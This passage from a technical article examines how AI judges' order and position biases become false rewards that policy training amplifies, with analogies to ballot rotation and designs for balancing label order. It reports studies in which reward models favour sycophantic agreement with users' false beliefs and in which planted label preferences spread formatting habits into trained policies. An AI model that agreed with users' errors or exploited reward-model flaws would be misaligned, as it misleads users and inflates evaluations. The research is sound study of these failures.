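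Some developers also use best-of-N selection to create training data. They take the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers as a preference pair for DPO, which passes the false reward on to the policy.

### Experiments on agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour it, and whether this preference predicts the effect of developers selecting for high rewards. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In others, the user doubts a model's previous answer and asks whether the model is sure.

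For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the rest. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, because the same procedure moved the behaviour in opposite directions on the two sets of prompts, and the score differences came from another model's answers.

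The reason for the score differences is less clear. The researchers produced the two kinds of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers may also have been more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred this style. Whether the reward models preferred the agreement or the style matters less for order effects, because a false reward can spread any feature it is attached to.

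The evidence from policy training is weaker. A model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its starting model. But the test compared only one pair of models and didn't isolate the effect of a reward error.

### Experiments on format

In an older experiment, reported in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for lists in the labels and followed it through to the policy. They first removed all examples containing lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with a list always beat the same answer without one. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the list.

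| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Answer with the list scores higher |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The researchers did the same for bold text. There, 0.70% of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

These results don't show that an order effect in 0.7% of labels would do as much. The added pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could learn only a format preference from them, and the rest of the data contained no lists to counteract it. When order is confounded, answers usually differ in many ways, and the false reward may spread across several features. The percentages also measure how often the answer with the list scores higher, not by how much, so they can't be converted into a value of δ.

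Next, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained policies using a reward model with both planted preferences. It scored bold text higher in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that rarely used bold text:

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, all data at once | 4.2% | 44.8% |
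| DPO, with new answers in three stages | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

In the staged DPO run, the odds of bold text grew about a hundredfold, while the odds of a list grew 3.4 times. The reward model preferred the two formats about equally often, so a developer couldn't have predicted this difference from its win rates. Bold text may have grown more because its score bonus was larger. The policies that wrote new answers during training increased their use of bold text much more than the one that learned from a fixed set.

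Not all of this growth came from the planted labels. In a related test with a different starting model, DPO made both formats more common even when the reward model's training data contained no planted pairs. Adding pairs that favoured bold text increased bold text further, which is the better evidence that the planted preference carried through. Best-of-N sampling had a milder effect. With the reward model that had both preferences, increasing N raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

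When the judge in a test shares the reward model's preferences, a growing bias can raise the test score, and a developer might mistake it for progress. After staged DPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test with an AI judge, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that improvement was probably real. However, the score adjusts for length but not for format, and in a separate test GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with bold text 89.5% of the time.

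Both sets of experiments concern features of the text itself, and neither varied the order in which a judge saw the answers. They support the claim that policy training and best-of-N selection can enlarge a preference already in the reward model, but they provide no evidence about how often order effects create such a preference.

### Removing the error from the reward

If developers know which feature has a false reward, they could subtract a penalty for it during policy training. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a behaviour from becoming more common than in the starting model. When the only difference in reward is a uniform bonus of δ, the penalty is δ. But if the feature also improves answers, this penalty removes the deserved part of its reward too. To correct only the order effect, developers would need to measure it, which requires some comparisons in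 the reverse order.

Later work suggests that penalties can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at β = 0.02, with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the shift. The result held across four random seeds per setting, but it comes from one policy and one reward model.

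Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one rewarded feature can push training towards correlated features. Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this shift, because it appears only in what the new policy writes. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to rule the shift out. This is a reason to prevent order effects from creating a false reward when collecting labels, rather than correct for it afterwards.

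### What happens with balanced order

When the order is balanced, the false reward is zero, so policy training has no order-based preference to enlarge. The reward signal is still weaker, though, which acts like a larger β.

Suppose summaries improve answers by 0.20, and the starting model includes them 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on an unbiased judge's labels would raise this share to 45%. The share would rise to 41% with a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 64.3% of the time, and to 26% with one that picks it 82.3% of the time. Training with either biased judge would still improve the policy, but by less than it should. If answers with summaries always came first, the 82.3% judge would create a false reward of 1.54 for summaries. At this β, that is enough to put a summary in practically every answer, even if summaries made no difference to quality.

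Lowering β to compensate for the smaller real gaps in reward also enlarges the effect of the reward model's chance errors, which don't shrink with the gaps. With the 82.3% judge, restoring the original effect of a small gap requires cutting β from 0.1 to 0.058, which makes the policy respond about 1.7 times as strongly to the chance errors.

A lower β also can't correct weakening that differs between subjects, as it does in Llama 3 70B's verdicts on product advertisements and paper abstracts. If a feature improves both by 0.20 and starts in 10% of each, training on that judge's labels at β = 0.1 would raise it to about 25% of advertisements and 42% of abstracts. Lowering β enough to correct the advertisements would make the policy overuse the feature in abstracts.

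## Repeated training rounds and judges inside the training loop

Developers often train in several rounds. In each round, the newly trained policy writes new answers, a judge compares them, and developers train the policy again on the verdicts. A false reward that barely matters in one round can return in the next. Whether the effects add up depends mainly on which model the penalty keeps the policy close to.

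### When a false reward builds up

One round of training multiplies the odds of a falsely rewarded feature by exp(δ/β). Suppose each round penalises distance from the policy that the previous round produced, and the same false reward returns every time. After T rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of

exp(Tδ/β)

With δ = 0.04 and β = 0.1, three rounds multiply the odds by about 3.3, which takes a feature from 10% of answers to about 27%. A single round at β/T would have the same effect, so updating the reference model each round in effect loosens the penalty.

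If every round instead keeps the policy close to the original model, the optimal policy depends only on that model and the current reward. Repeating a round with the same reward therefore leaves the target unchanged, though it can move the policy closer to that target if the earlier round stopped short.

| Rounds | Held to the previous policy, δ = 0.04 | Held to the previous policy, δ = 0.20 | Held to the original model, δ = 0.04 |
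|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 45% | 14% |
| 3 | 27% | 98% | 14% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 86% | over 99.9% | 14% |

If order is balanced in every round, no false reward accumulates. False rewards can also cancel across rounds, for example if answers with the feature come first in one round and second in the next, because only the total matters.

The original cause of a false reward doesn't have to recur. Suppose developers compare each new policy's answers with the previous policy's and always show the newer answer first. If the last round multiplied a feature's odds by exp(δ/β), the newer answer has the feature in a share σ(δ/β) of the pairs where only one answer has it. The feature therefore comes first more often than not, and a judge that favours the first answer gives it another false reward. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers with probability s, the new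 false reward is, for small δ, about

δ · (2s − 1) / β

An accidental shift in the policy therefore grows if the judge's net lean, 2s − 1, is larger than β, and fades if it is smaller. At β = 0.1, the threshold is reached when the judge picks the first answer 55% of the time. If the judge picks it 64.3% of the time, a false reward of 0.04 grows to 0.11 in the next round, then 0.29, then 0.53, and levels off near 0.59. If the judge favours the second answer, the false reward changes sign every round. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum and that the reward model assigns the reward to the feature itself.

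In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, in which the newer model's answer is always preferred. They trained small language models to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran DPO repeatedly, each time using the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. A judge with an overwhelming position bias would produce the same labels if the latest model's answer always appeared in the judge's favoured position.

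When each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, which also served as the reference for the penalty, the traits often grew until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, they mostly didn't grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but the growth stopped after the second cycle. This agrees with the formula, but restarting changes both the initial weights and the penalty's reference model, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

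Growth can slow or stop as a feature becomes common, because it can't appear in more than 100% of answers and pairs in which both answers have it provide no information about it. If 10% of answers have the feature, the two answers differ on it in 18% of pairs. That share rises to 50% when half the answers have it, then falls to under 10% when 95% do. Labels on those pairs can still favor the feature, but the reward model has fewer of them to learn from. A feature that varies by degree, such as length, doesn't have this limit.

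Differences in real quality can also counteract a lean in the labels. If a feature lowers the correct reward by more than δ, repeated training makes it rarer, and many features become more harmful as they grow stronger. Roe and colleagues found that by the fourth cycle of one DPO run, sentences had become very short and the text repetitive. Their labels always favoured the newer model, however bad its answers were, so nothing in the data discouraged this. An AI judge with a mild lean would probably have eventually started to prefer the original model's answers.

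### A model that judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes and judges the answers. Each round therefore changes the judge along with the policy, so an order bias that developers measured before training may not last.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and two universities had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters write answers, score each answer out of five with an explanation, and compare pairs of these judgments to decide which was more accurate. The model scored answers one at a time, so order could affect only the comparisons between judgments. The researchers ran those comparisons in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. They then used DPO to train the model on its preferences among answers and among judgments.

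After one round of this training, the model picked the first-shown judgment much more often:

| Pairs of judgments | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |

The increase doesn't seem to come from a larger number of close pairs. The averages imply that about 40% of pairs had equal scores in both iterations, and the first-shown pick rate rose both for those pairs and for the rest. The training data also didn't directly reward the model for choosing the first judgment, because the researchers trained it to write answers and judgments, not to compare judgments. The lean changed direction, apparently as a side effect of this training.

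At 87.8%, balanced order would preserve only about 43% of a small gap between two judgments. The researchers report that position bias persisted despite their precautions and hindered further improvement in the third iteration. They trained the model's judging only in the first two iterations, but its answers kept improving through all four, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This may be partly because the model scored answers one at a time, which protected the answer labels from the growing position bias.

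A model that compares its own answers side by side would be more exposed to order effects. Suppose it picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time in the first round, 64.3% in the second and 82.3% in the third, and answers with a certain feature are always shown first. The false rewards for that feature would add up to 2.33, almost four times the total of 0.60 for a judge that stayed at 55%. If the order were balanced, the model's growing preference for the first answer would create no false reward, but the policy would learn less about close pairs with each round.

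### A judge trained on another judge's verdicts

Developers often train a smaller judge to imitate a larger one. A judge that compares two answers reads them together, so it can learn to favor a position as well as a kind of text.

Whether the smaller judge picks up the larger judge's lean should depend on how developers store the verdicts. If the training examples keep each pair in the order the larger judge saw, a smaller judge that imitates it accurately will also copy the lean. For example, if the larger judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, the smaller one would learn to do the same. If the developers record which answer won and then reshuffle the pairs, the winner is equally likely to be in either place, and the smaller judge has no lean to copy. But if order was correlated with the answers' content in the original comparisons, the labels would still do harm after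 reshuffling, because they would keep the false preference about content.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Writing-Zero*. They wanted to train a judge of creative writing, which has no correct answers to check against. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1,000 pairs of Chinese texts, each in both orders, and it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the preference already recorded in their dataset. This left half the pairs, which in both orders gave 1,000 examples for training a judge based on Qwen3-32B.

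The new judge at first tended to favour the second text instead. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on pairs in balanced order, rewarding it for choosing the text marked as preferred in the dataset. The rate at which it picked the first text gradually approached 50%, but still varied from batch to batch.

Claude's position bias didn't carry over to the new judge, but this is weak evidence about whether such biases transfer, because the filter had already removed the bias from the training examples. In every pair that remained, the same text won whether it was placed first or second. Yet the judge trained on these perfectly balanced examples still had a position bias, which may have come from the Qwen model or from the fine-tuning. Developers therefore need to measure the new judge's bias even if they have removed the old judge's.

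A cleaner test would train two judges on all of Claude's verdicts, including the inconsistent ones. One judge's training examples would keep the order Claude saw, and the other's would shuffle it. The difference between the two judges' pick rates would show how much of the lean passes to a judge through training.

### A comparing judge as the source of reward

A judge that compares answers can also replace the reward model during reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the judge compares it with a reference answer, and the verdict becomes the reward. If the policy's answer is always shown in the same position, every reward includes an order effect, but this is often less harmful than one might expect.

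One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is the judge's log-odds that the policy's answer beats the reference. If the policy's answer always comes first, the order effect adds b to every reward in the group and to their average, so the advantages don't change. The best policy under the penalised objective doesn't change either, even without a group average, because an equal bonus for every answer to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

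If the reward is a win or a loss, the bonus is no longer the same for every answer. With b = 0.59, an answer as good as the reference wins 64% of the time instead of 50%, and a better answer with a gap of 1 wins 83% instead of 73%. The better answer still wins more often, but its advantage falls from 23 percentage points to 19. With a much stronger lean, nearly every answer in the group would win, and the policy would have little to learn from.

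A judge's order lean creates a false preference when it varies with the answer. If coming first adds 0.59 to the log-odds of answers with lists and 0.20 to those of other answers, lists gain a false reward of 0.39. The group average can't remove this difference. This could easily happen with judges like those in Yin and colleagues' résumé test, which favoured the first option among strong candidates and the second among weak ones.

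For each prompt, Jia and colleagues picked one of the policy's own sampled answers at random as the reference. Their writing judge compared each of the other answers with it, and an answer got +1 for beating the reference and −1 otherwise. They didn't subtract the average reward because, they argue, it is already zero. That is true if the judge favors neither position or the order is balanced. But if the answer being scored always came first and the judge picked the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, the average would be +0.2. Training can't make every answer more likely at once, so this would mostly add noise.

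A strong lean could also cause a problem because the method discards prompts whose average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. A judge at 82.3% would give evenly matched answers an average of about 0.65, so the filter would discard most of these prompts. The actual judge was close to 50% by the end of its training, and the resulting policies did well. Human raters compared one of these policies with its starting model on 166 test prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 47 prompts and the starting model on 13, and judged the two equal on the rest.

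Other judges, such as RRM-7B, would be much riskier in this role. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, RRM-7B's accuracy on one benchmark changed by 46 points when the researchers reversed every pair. Its average over the two orders was 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so position determined many of its verdicts. Across six benchmarks, its accuracy changed by 22 points on average. The accuracy of the paper's own judge, part of a system called Rubric-ARM, changed by only 1.3 points.

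When Rubric-ARM supplies the reward, it compares each sampled answer with a reference in both orders and averages the two verdicts. A policy trained this way averaged 55.4 on a set of instruction-following and preference tests, compared with 52.3 with a different judge and 46.8 before training. The two judges differ in many ways besides position bias, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the bias matters. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran three rounds of DPO using only pairs where the same answer won in both orders, and average performance rose in every round. We would expect this if there were no false reward to accumulate, but a harmless habit could also have grown without showing up in the average scores.

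*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) provides better evidence that a large lean can be fairly harmless. Its three AI judges compared pairs of images, and their agreement with human choices fell by 30 to 35 points when the researchers swapped the images. A drop that large requires a net lean of at least 30 points. The researchers used these judges to train an image generator by sampling two images from the generator's current version and rewarding the one the judge preferred. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, rose from 0.66 to between 0.72 and 0.77. Adding written criteria to the judges' prompts raised it a little further, to between 0.74 and 0.80.

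The way the comparisons were arranged may explain why training still worked. Two independent samples from the same policy are equally likely to contain any given feature, so their order is unrelated to their content. The judge's lean toward one position then weakens the signal without creating a false preference. Comparisons between the policy's answers and another model's lack this protection, unless the developers balance the order or the position bonus cancels within the group.

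### Reward models that favour a place in a list

In all these cases, order can affect the policy only through features of the answers. But many users' questions contain a list of options, and the order of that list is part of the input to both the policy and the reward model. A policy can therefore learn a position bias directly.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such a bias in all five reward models they tested, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They gave each model questions with several possible answers and checked whether the correct answer scored highest. Then they moved the correct answer to other places in the list. They tested one version with the options lettered A to D and another with the four options written into a sentence, as in "The answer is either" followed by the options.

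Four of the models did better when the correct option came first rather than last, and an older model showed the opposite pattern. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. When the options were listed in a sentence, the accuracy of one Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B differed by 24.3 points on school maths problems between having the correct option first and having it last, but by only 1.8 points on a broad test of academic knowledge. The older model's accuracy differed by 37.2 and 19.1 points on the same two tests.

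These percentages don't give a value of δ, so suppose, for illustration, that a reward model adds 0.20 to answers that choose the first of two equally good options. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially chose each option half the time would end up choosing the first 88% of the time. Balancing the order in which a judge sees the two responses wouldn't prevent this, because both responses answer the same prompt, with the options listed in the same order. Developers would also have to vary the order of the options inside the prompts.

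Fein and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias a policy would learn. Developers sometimes use a trained policy as the judge for the next round, and a judge that compares two options sees them listed in its prompt. If a policy learned to favour the first option in a list, it could therefore bring that bias into the new labels.

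## Rotating and randomizing which answer is shown first

A judge's bias towards one position does much less harm when the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. Election officials have tried for decades to achieve the same thing on ballots. Some of their methods give every candidate an equal chance of being drawn for first place, while others list every candidate first on an equal number of ballots. Both are fair to candidates, but only the second limits how much order affects the actual result.

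### Four ways to order a ballot

California randomly draws the letters of the alphabet 82 days before an election to set the order of candidates on the ballot. For state legislative seats, one draw sets the order for the whole district unless the district crosses a county line, in which case each county holds its own draw, according to the California Secretary of State. The Secretary of State's *Results of Randomized Alphabet Drawing* (2025) gives an alphabet that starts J, Y, B, K, G and ends with I. Where a single draw covers a district, a candidate called Jones would probably be listed first on every ballot. Although every candidate had the same chance of being first before the draw, Jones would then get all the extra votes that come from being listed first.

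In a statewide contest with seven candidates, rotating the names through 80 Assembly districts would put three candidates first in 12 districts each and the other four first in 11 each. That is nearly equal by district but less equal by voter, because turnout can differ between districts with similar populations. Ho and Imai also point out that the districts run from north to south and that the rotation isn't random. The draw can only give each candidate one of seven fixed sets of districts, so George W. Bush could come first in unusually Republican ones in 2000.

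Districts can also differ in how many voters choose a candidate because that candidate is listed first. Suppose Smith and one opponent would tie without this effect, and each is listed first for half the voters. Being listed first rather than second adds three points to a candidate's share in the districts where Smith is first, because few voters there know the candidates, and one point in the other districts. Smith gets 51.5% where Smith is listed first and 49.5% elsewhere, and so wins with 50.5% overall.

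Ohio rotates the names on these ballots without a lottery. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Office type ballots* section, election boards number the precincts, list the names alphabetically in the first one, and move the top name to the bottom in each precinct after that. On absentee ballots, each name must appear in each position about equally often. Precincts are much smaller than Assembly districts, so the rotation repeats many more times and one unusual precinct matters less. But the rotation doesn't account for how many voters each precinct has. In a two-candidate race, if odd-numbered precincts had 600 voters each and even-numbered ones had 400, one candidate would come first for 60% of the voters.

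The Australian state of Tasmania varies the order of candidates from one ballot paper to the next. Officials draw the first order by lot, using slips of paper in identical opaque spheres, as the Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Approval 89(2)a* (2005) describes. A fixed table then converts this order into several versions of the ballot. Under the Commission's *Approval 97(10)* (2022), the printer cycles through the versions in sequence, so neighbouring papers in a pile have different orders. The system is called Robson Rotation, after the politician who proposed it in 1979. It equalizes exposure within each polling place, so it matters little if voters in one town know less about the candidates than voters in another.

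### The same schemes for preference labels

Developers have more freedom than election officials, since a judge can compare the same pair twice and a voter can't vote twice.

| Labelling scheme | Closest ballot scheme | What it equalizes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for the whole dataset | One draw for a contest | Chances before the draw | The whole order effect |
| A coin toss for each pair | A separate draw for each voter | Chances, and roughly exposure in large samples | Chance imbalance |
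| Rotation within groups of similar prompts | Rotation across districts or precincts | Exposure within each group | Imbalance on features that the groups ignore |
| Every pair shown both ways | None | Exposure for every pair | Unequal gains from coming first |

Tossing one coin for a whole dataset, like drawing one order for a California legislative ballot, is fair only on average over many draws. The new model's answers get a false reward of b if the coin puts them first throughout, and −b if it puts the old model's first. These average to zero over many datasets, but the developer trains on only one. Li and Ding (2026) exclude this arrangement from their proofs in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* because, when every batch uses the same random order, the averages converge to values that depend on the draw, however many verdicts the judge gives.

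Rotating the order within each subject is useful because a dataset can be balanced overall but badly unbalanced within subjects. In tests by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3 8B picked the first option 63% of the time for products and 17% for papers. Suppose a developer used this judge on equal numbers of product and paper pairs, showing the new model's answer first for every product and second for every paper. The new model would come first half the time, but if all the answers were equally good, it would still win 63% of the product pairs and 83% of the paper pairs, or 73% overall.

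If a file alternates between products and papers, a script that alternates the order from row to row could accidentally show every product pair in one order and every paper pair in the other. It's safer to sort the pairs by subject, shuffle them within each subject, and then alternate. Ohio's ballots have a similar weakness when several contests share a page. If one contest has two names and another has four, four versions of the ballot complete both rotations, but each name in the smaller contest comes first only alongside the same two names in the larger one. A labelling script would have the same problem if it switched between two wordings of the judge's instructions every time it switched the order of the answers.

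Showing every pair in both orders balances every feature across the two positions, including features that nobody thought to group by. It requires twice as many verdicts, and the developer has to decide what to do when a pair's two verdicts differ.

A developer can sometimes estimate the order bias without showing any pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues derive a condition for separating the order term from quality, and it also covers designs that show each pair in only one order. With three models, for example, a developer could always show A before B, B before C, and C before A. The quality gaps for these three pairs add up to zero, so the log-odds in favour of the first-shown answer add up to 3b, where b is the order term. This only works if the judge has the same order term for all three pairs. A judge with circular preferences, who liked A over B, B over C and C over A, would give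 the same result without any order bias.

### Coin tosses and exact balance

Tossing a coin to order each pair rarely splits a sample exactly in half. If 100 pairs each contain one answer with some rare feature, the number of pairs that show that answer first has a standard deviation of 5, so a split of 55 to 45 is typical. With that split, a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 55% of the time gives the feature 50.5% of the wins, which corresponds to a false reward of 0.02. At β = 0.1, policy training would multiply the feature's odds by about 1.2. With 10,000 pairs, a typical split is 50.5% to 49.5%, and the false reward is a tenth as large.

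| Judge picks the first of two equal answers | False reward, 100 pairs | Odds multiplied by | False reward, 10,000 pairs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| 64.3% | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.006 | 1.06 |
| 82.3% | 0.13 | 3.6 | 0.013 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.020 | 1.2 |

These are typical sizes, but a large dataset has many rare features. Among a thousand features with 100 pairs each, chance alone would give a few a split of 65 to 35 or worse, which triples the false reward.

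A developer should, though, compare the error from uneven order with the ordinary randomness of the verdicts before trying to balance the order exactly. Even when each answer is shown first exactly half the time, 100 verdicts on equally good answers typically miss an even result by about five wins, which shifts the estimated reward by about 0.20. For the 55% judge, this is ten times the error from uneven order, so exact balance would barely help. Collecting 100 verdicts on new pairs would probably help more than repeating 100 comparisons in the opposite order.

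Exact balance helps more when the judge has a strong lean. With random order, the 82.3% judge needs about 2.9 times as many labels as an unbiased one to measure a small quality gap equally well. If each kind of answer comes first exactly half the time, it needs only about 1.7 times as many. The judge in the last row of the table runs at temperature 0, and its order term is larger than every quality gap in the sample. Its verdicts have no other source of randomness, so chance imbalance in the order causes all of the error, and exact balance removes it.

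*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested different ways of ordering the list of scores a judge chooses from. Each answer's score was the average of ten ratings, made with ten exactly balanced orders, ten random orders, or one fixed order repeated ten times. Balanced and random orders produced scores that agreed with human ratings about equally well, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Balanced orders did clearly better than the fixed order in 8 of the 12, mostly with strongly biased judges.

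The researchers also found that three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%.

### Lists of several answers

Some judges see more than two answers at once. Four answers have 24 possible orders and six have 720, so developers usually choose a few. The simplest choice is cyclic rotation, which repeatedly moves the first answer to the end. For four answers, this gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. California and Ohio rotate candidates' names on ballots in the same way.

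These orders form a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column, so every answer appears in every place once. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a proof that averaging over the rotations cancels position bias exactly if each place adds a fixed number of percentage points to the answer shown there. These offsets must sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 100%, so an answer shown once in every place gains nothing overall. But the assumption can't hold for strong preferences, because a place that adds ten points to an answer at 50% can't add ten points to an answer at 95%. If the bias is instead constant in log-odds, rotation still balances the places but shrinks the gaps between answers, as it does for pairs.

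Putting each answer in each position equally often also doesn't balance which answer comes before which. In the four rotations above, A comes before B three times out of four. The Tasmanian Government's *Electoral Regulations 2025* (2025) use a better set: if the first order is written as ABCD, the others are DCAB, BADC and CDBA. A third set comes from the statistician E. J. Williams, who worked on experiments where each subject receives several treatments in a row and one treatment may affect the response to the next. *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) gives a four-item example.

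| | Cyclic rotation | Tasmania | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | ABCD, DCAB, BADC, CDBA | ACDB, BDCA, CBAD, DABC |
| Times each answer has each place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Times A comes anywhere before B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Times A comes directly before B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Times A comes directly before C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the Williams square puts every answer directly before every other answer exactly once. When the number of answers is even, it needs no more orders than rotation. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) explains that an odd number requires two squares, and so twice as many orders.

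When a judge goes through a list one item at a time, its verdict on an item can depend on the item before it. Li and Ding had three AI judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, and repeated this 200 times in random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern. Cyclic rotation of four items puts B right after A in three of the four orders, so B is at a disadvantage in those orders if A is excellent. A Williams square instead has each item follow every other item equally often. Li and Ding find that this can make it easier to identify the best item when several are close in quality, without any extra verdicts.

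Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, identify a kind of order effect that rotation doesn't reduce at all. They call it a precedence cycle, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Two of these three conditions hold in each of the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, so the effect is the same every time and averaging can't remove it. Only one holds in each of the reversed orders, CBA, BAC and ACB. A developer who checks for order effects by comparing the three rotations won't find this one either.

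One study measured how much of the variation due to order remained after averaging results over six orders of six-option exam questions. With Qwen3.8-27B, 16.6% remained with random orders, 13.5% with cyclic rotation and 5.2% with a Williams square. The Williams square also left the least variation in all five judges tested on lists of four answers. But across seven models, accuracy was only 0.69 percentage points higher with Williams squares than with rotation, a difference that did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

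The neighbour problem arises in Tasmanian elections, where voters rank the candidates and some simply number the names from top to bottom. *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania* (Hawkey, 2008) gives an example with five candidates and five versions of the ballot. When B has the fewest votes and drops out, every top-to-bottom vote on the version BDAEC passes to D. D now has these voters' support on two of the five versions, while each remaining rival has it on only one. Hawkey suggested adding five more versions that keep the top name and reverse the order of the rest. D would then collect such votes on three of ten versions rather than two of five. Tasmania's House of Assembly elections now use twice as many versions as there are names in a column, according to *Proportional Representation*, a guide from the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities (ECANZ).

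Filtering out answers after their order is assigned can unbalance how often each one comes first. Suppose a script assigns the four cyclic orders of answers A, B, C and D, and a later step deletes C because it is empty. The lists become ABD, BDA, DAB and DAB, so D comes first in half of them. Developers should therefore assign the orders after filtering.

Balanced lists can also mislead developers who compare groups of answers. Suppose one group contains a strong answer and a weak one, with log-odds of acceptance of 2 and −2, and another contains two average answers, both at 0. Each group has an average acceptance rate of 50%. If earlier items in the list make the judge stricter and lower every answer's log-odds by 1, the rates become 39% and 27%. Reordering can't remove this difference because every answer received the same shift. Li and Ding prove that averages over random orders can be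 wrong in this way however many verdicts the developer collects. They recommend fitting a statistical model that includes the effect of earlier ratings, which requires a record of the order.

### When some answers gain more from coming first

Showing a pair both ways cancels the order term if both answers gain equally from first place. Suppose instead that answer i gains b_i and answer j gains b_j. The log-odds that i wins are

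Δ + b_i, if i comes first

Δ − b_j, if j comes first

and their average is

Δ + ½(b_i − b_j)

Showing each kind of answer first equally often still leaves half the difference between what they gain from coming first. If answers with lists gain 0.59 and other answers gain 0.20, lists still get a false reward of about 0.20. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time would give lists the same false reward if they came first in every pair. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias.

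Ballot rotation has the same limit. Incumbents in California's local elections gain more from first place than other candidates do, so giving everyone an equal number of first places still helps incumbents most. In Tasmania's 2006 election, rotation put each name at the top equally often, but Hawkey found from the ballot papers that stronger candidates received up to three times as many top-to-bottom votes as weaker ones. Hawkey's explanation is that many of these voters really preferred the top candidate and then numbered the rest in order.

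The vote totals can't show whether Hawkey is right, and neither can judging each pair in both orders. Suppose one judge rates lists and prose equally, but adds 0.59 to the log-odds for a list when it comes first and 0.20 for prose when it comes first. Another judge prefers lists by 0.195 and adds 0.395 to whichever answer comes first. Both judges have log-odds of 0.59 in favour of the list when it comes first and −0.20 when it comes second, so no amount of swapping can distinguish them. A developer would need evidence from outside the comparison, such as human preferences or the judge's scores for each answer on its own.

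## Combining verdicts from both orders into one label

Judging a pair in both orders gives two verdicts, which the developer has to combine into one preference label. If the verdicts differ, the developer can average them, record a tie, discard the pair, or use the disagreement to estimate the judge's lean. Under the order-term model, all of these rules stop a constant lean from favouring either answer. But the size of the quality gaps the reward model learns depends on the rule, and some rules use far more of the data than others.

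The earlier judge slightly prefers answer y1 (Δ = 0.4) and picks the first of two equal answers 64.3% of the time (b = 0.59). It picks y1 73% of the time when y1 comes first and 45% when y1 comes second. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn from many such pairs, for this judge and for one with the same preference but a stronger lean toward the first answer.

| Rule | Gap learned, 64.3% judge | Gap learned, 82.3% judge | Pairs used |
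|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, y1 always first | 0.99 | 1.94 | All |
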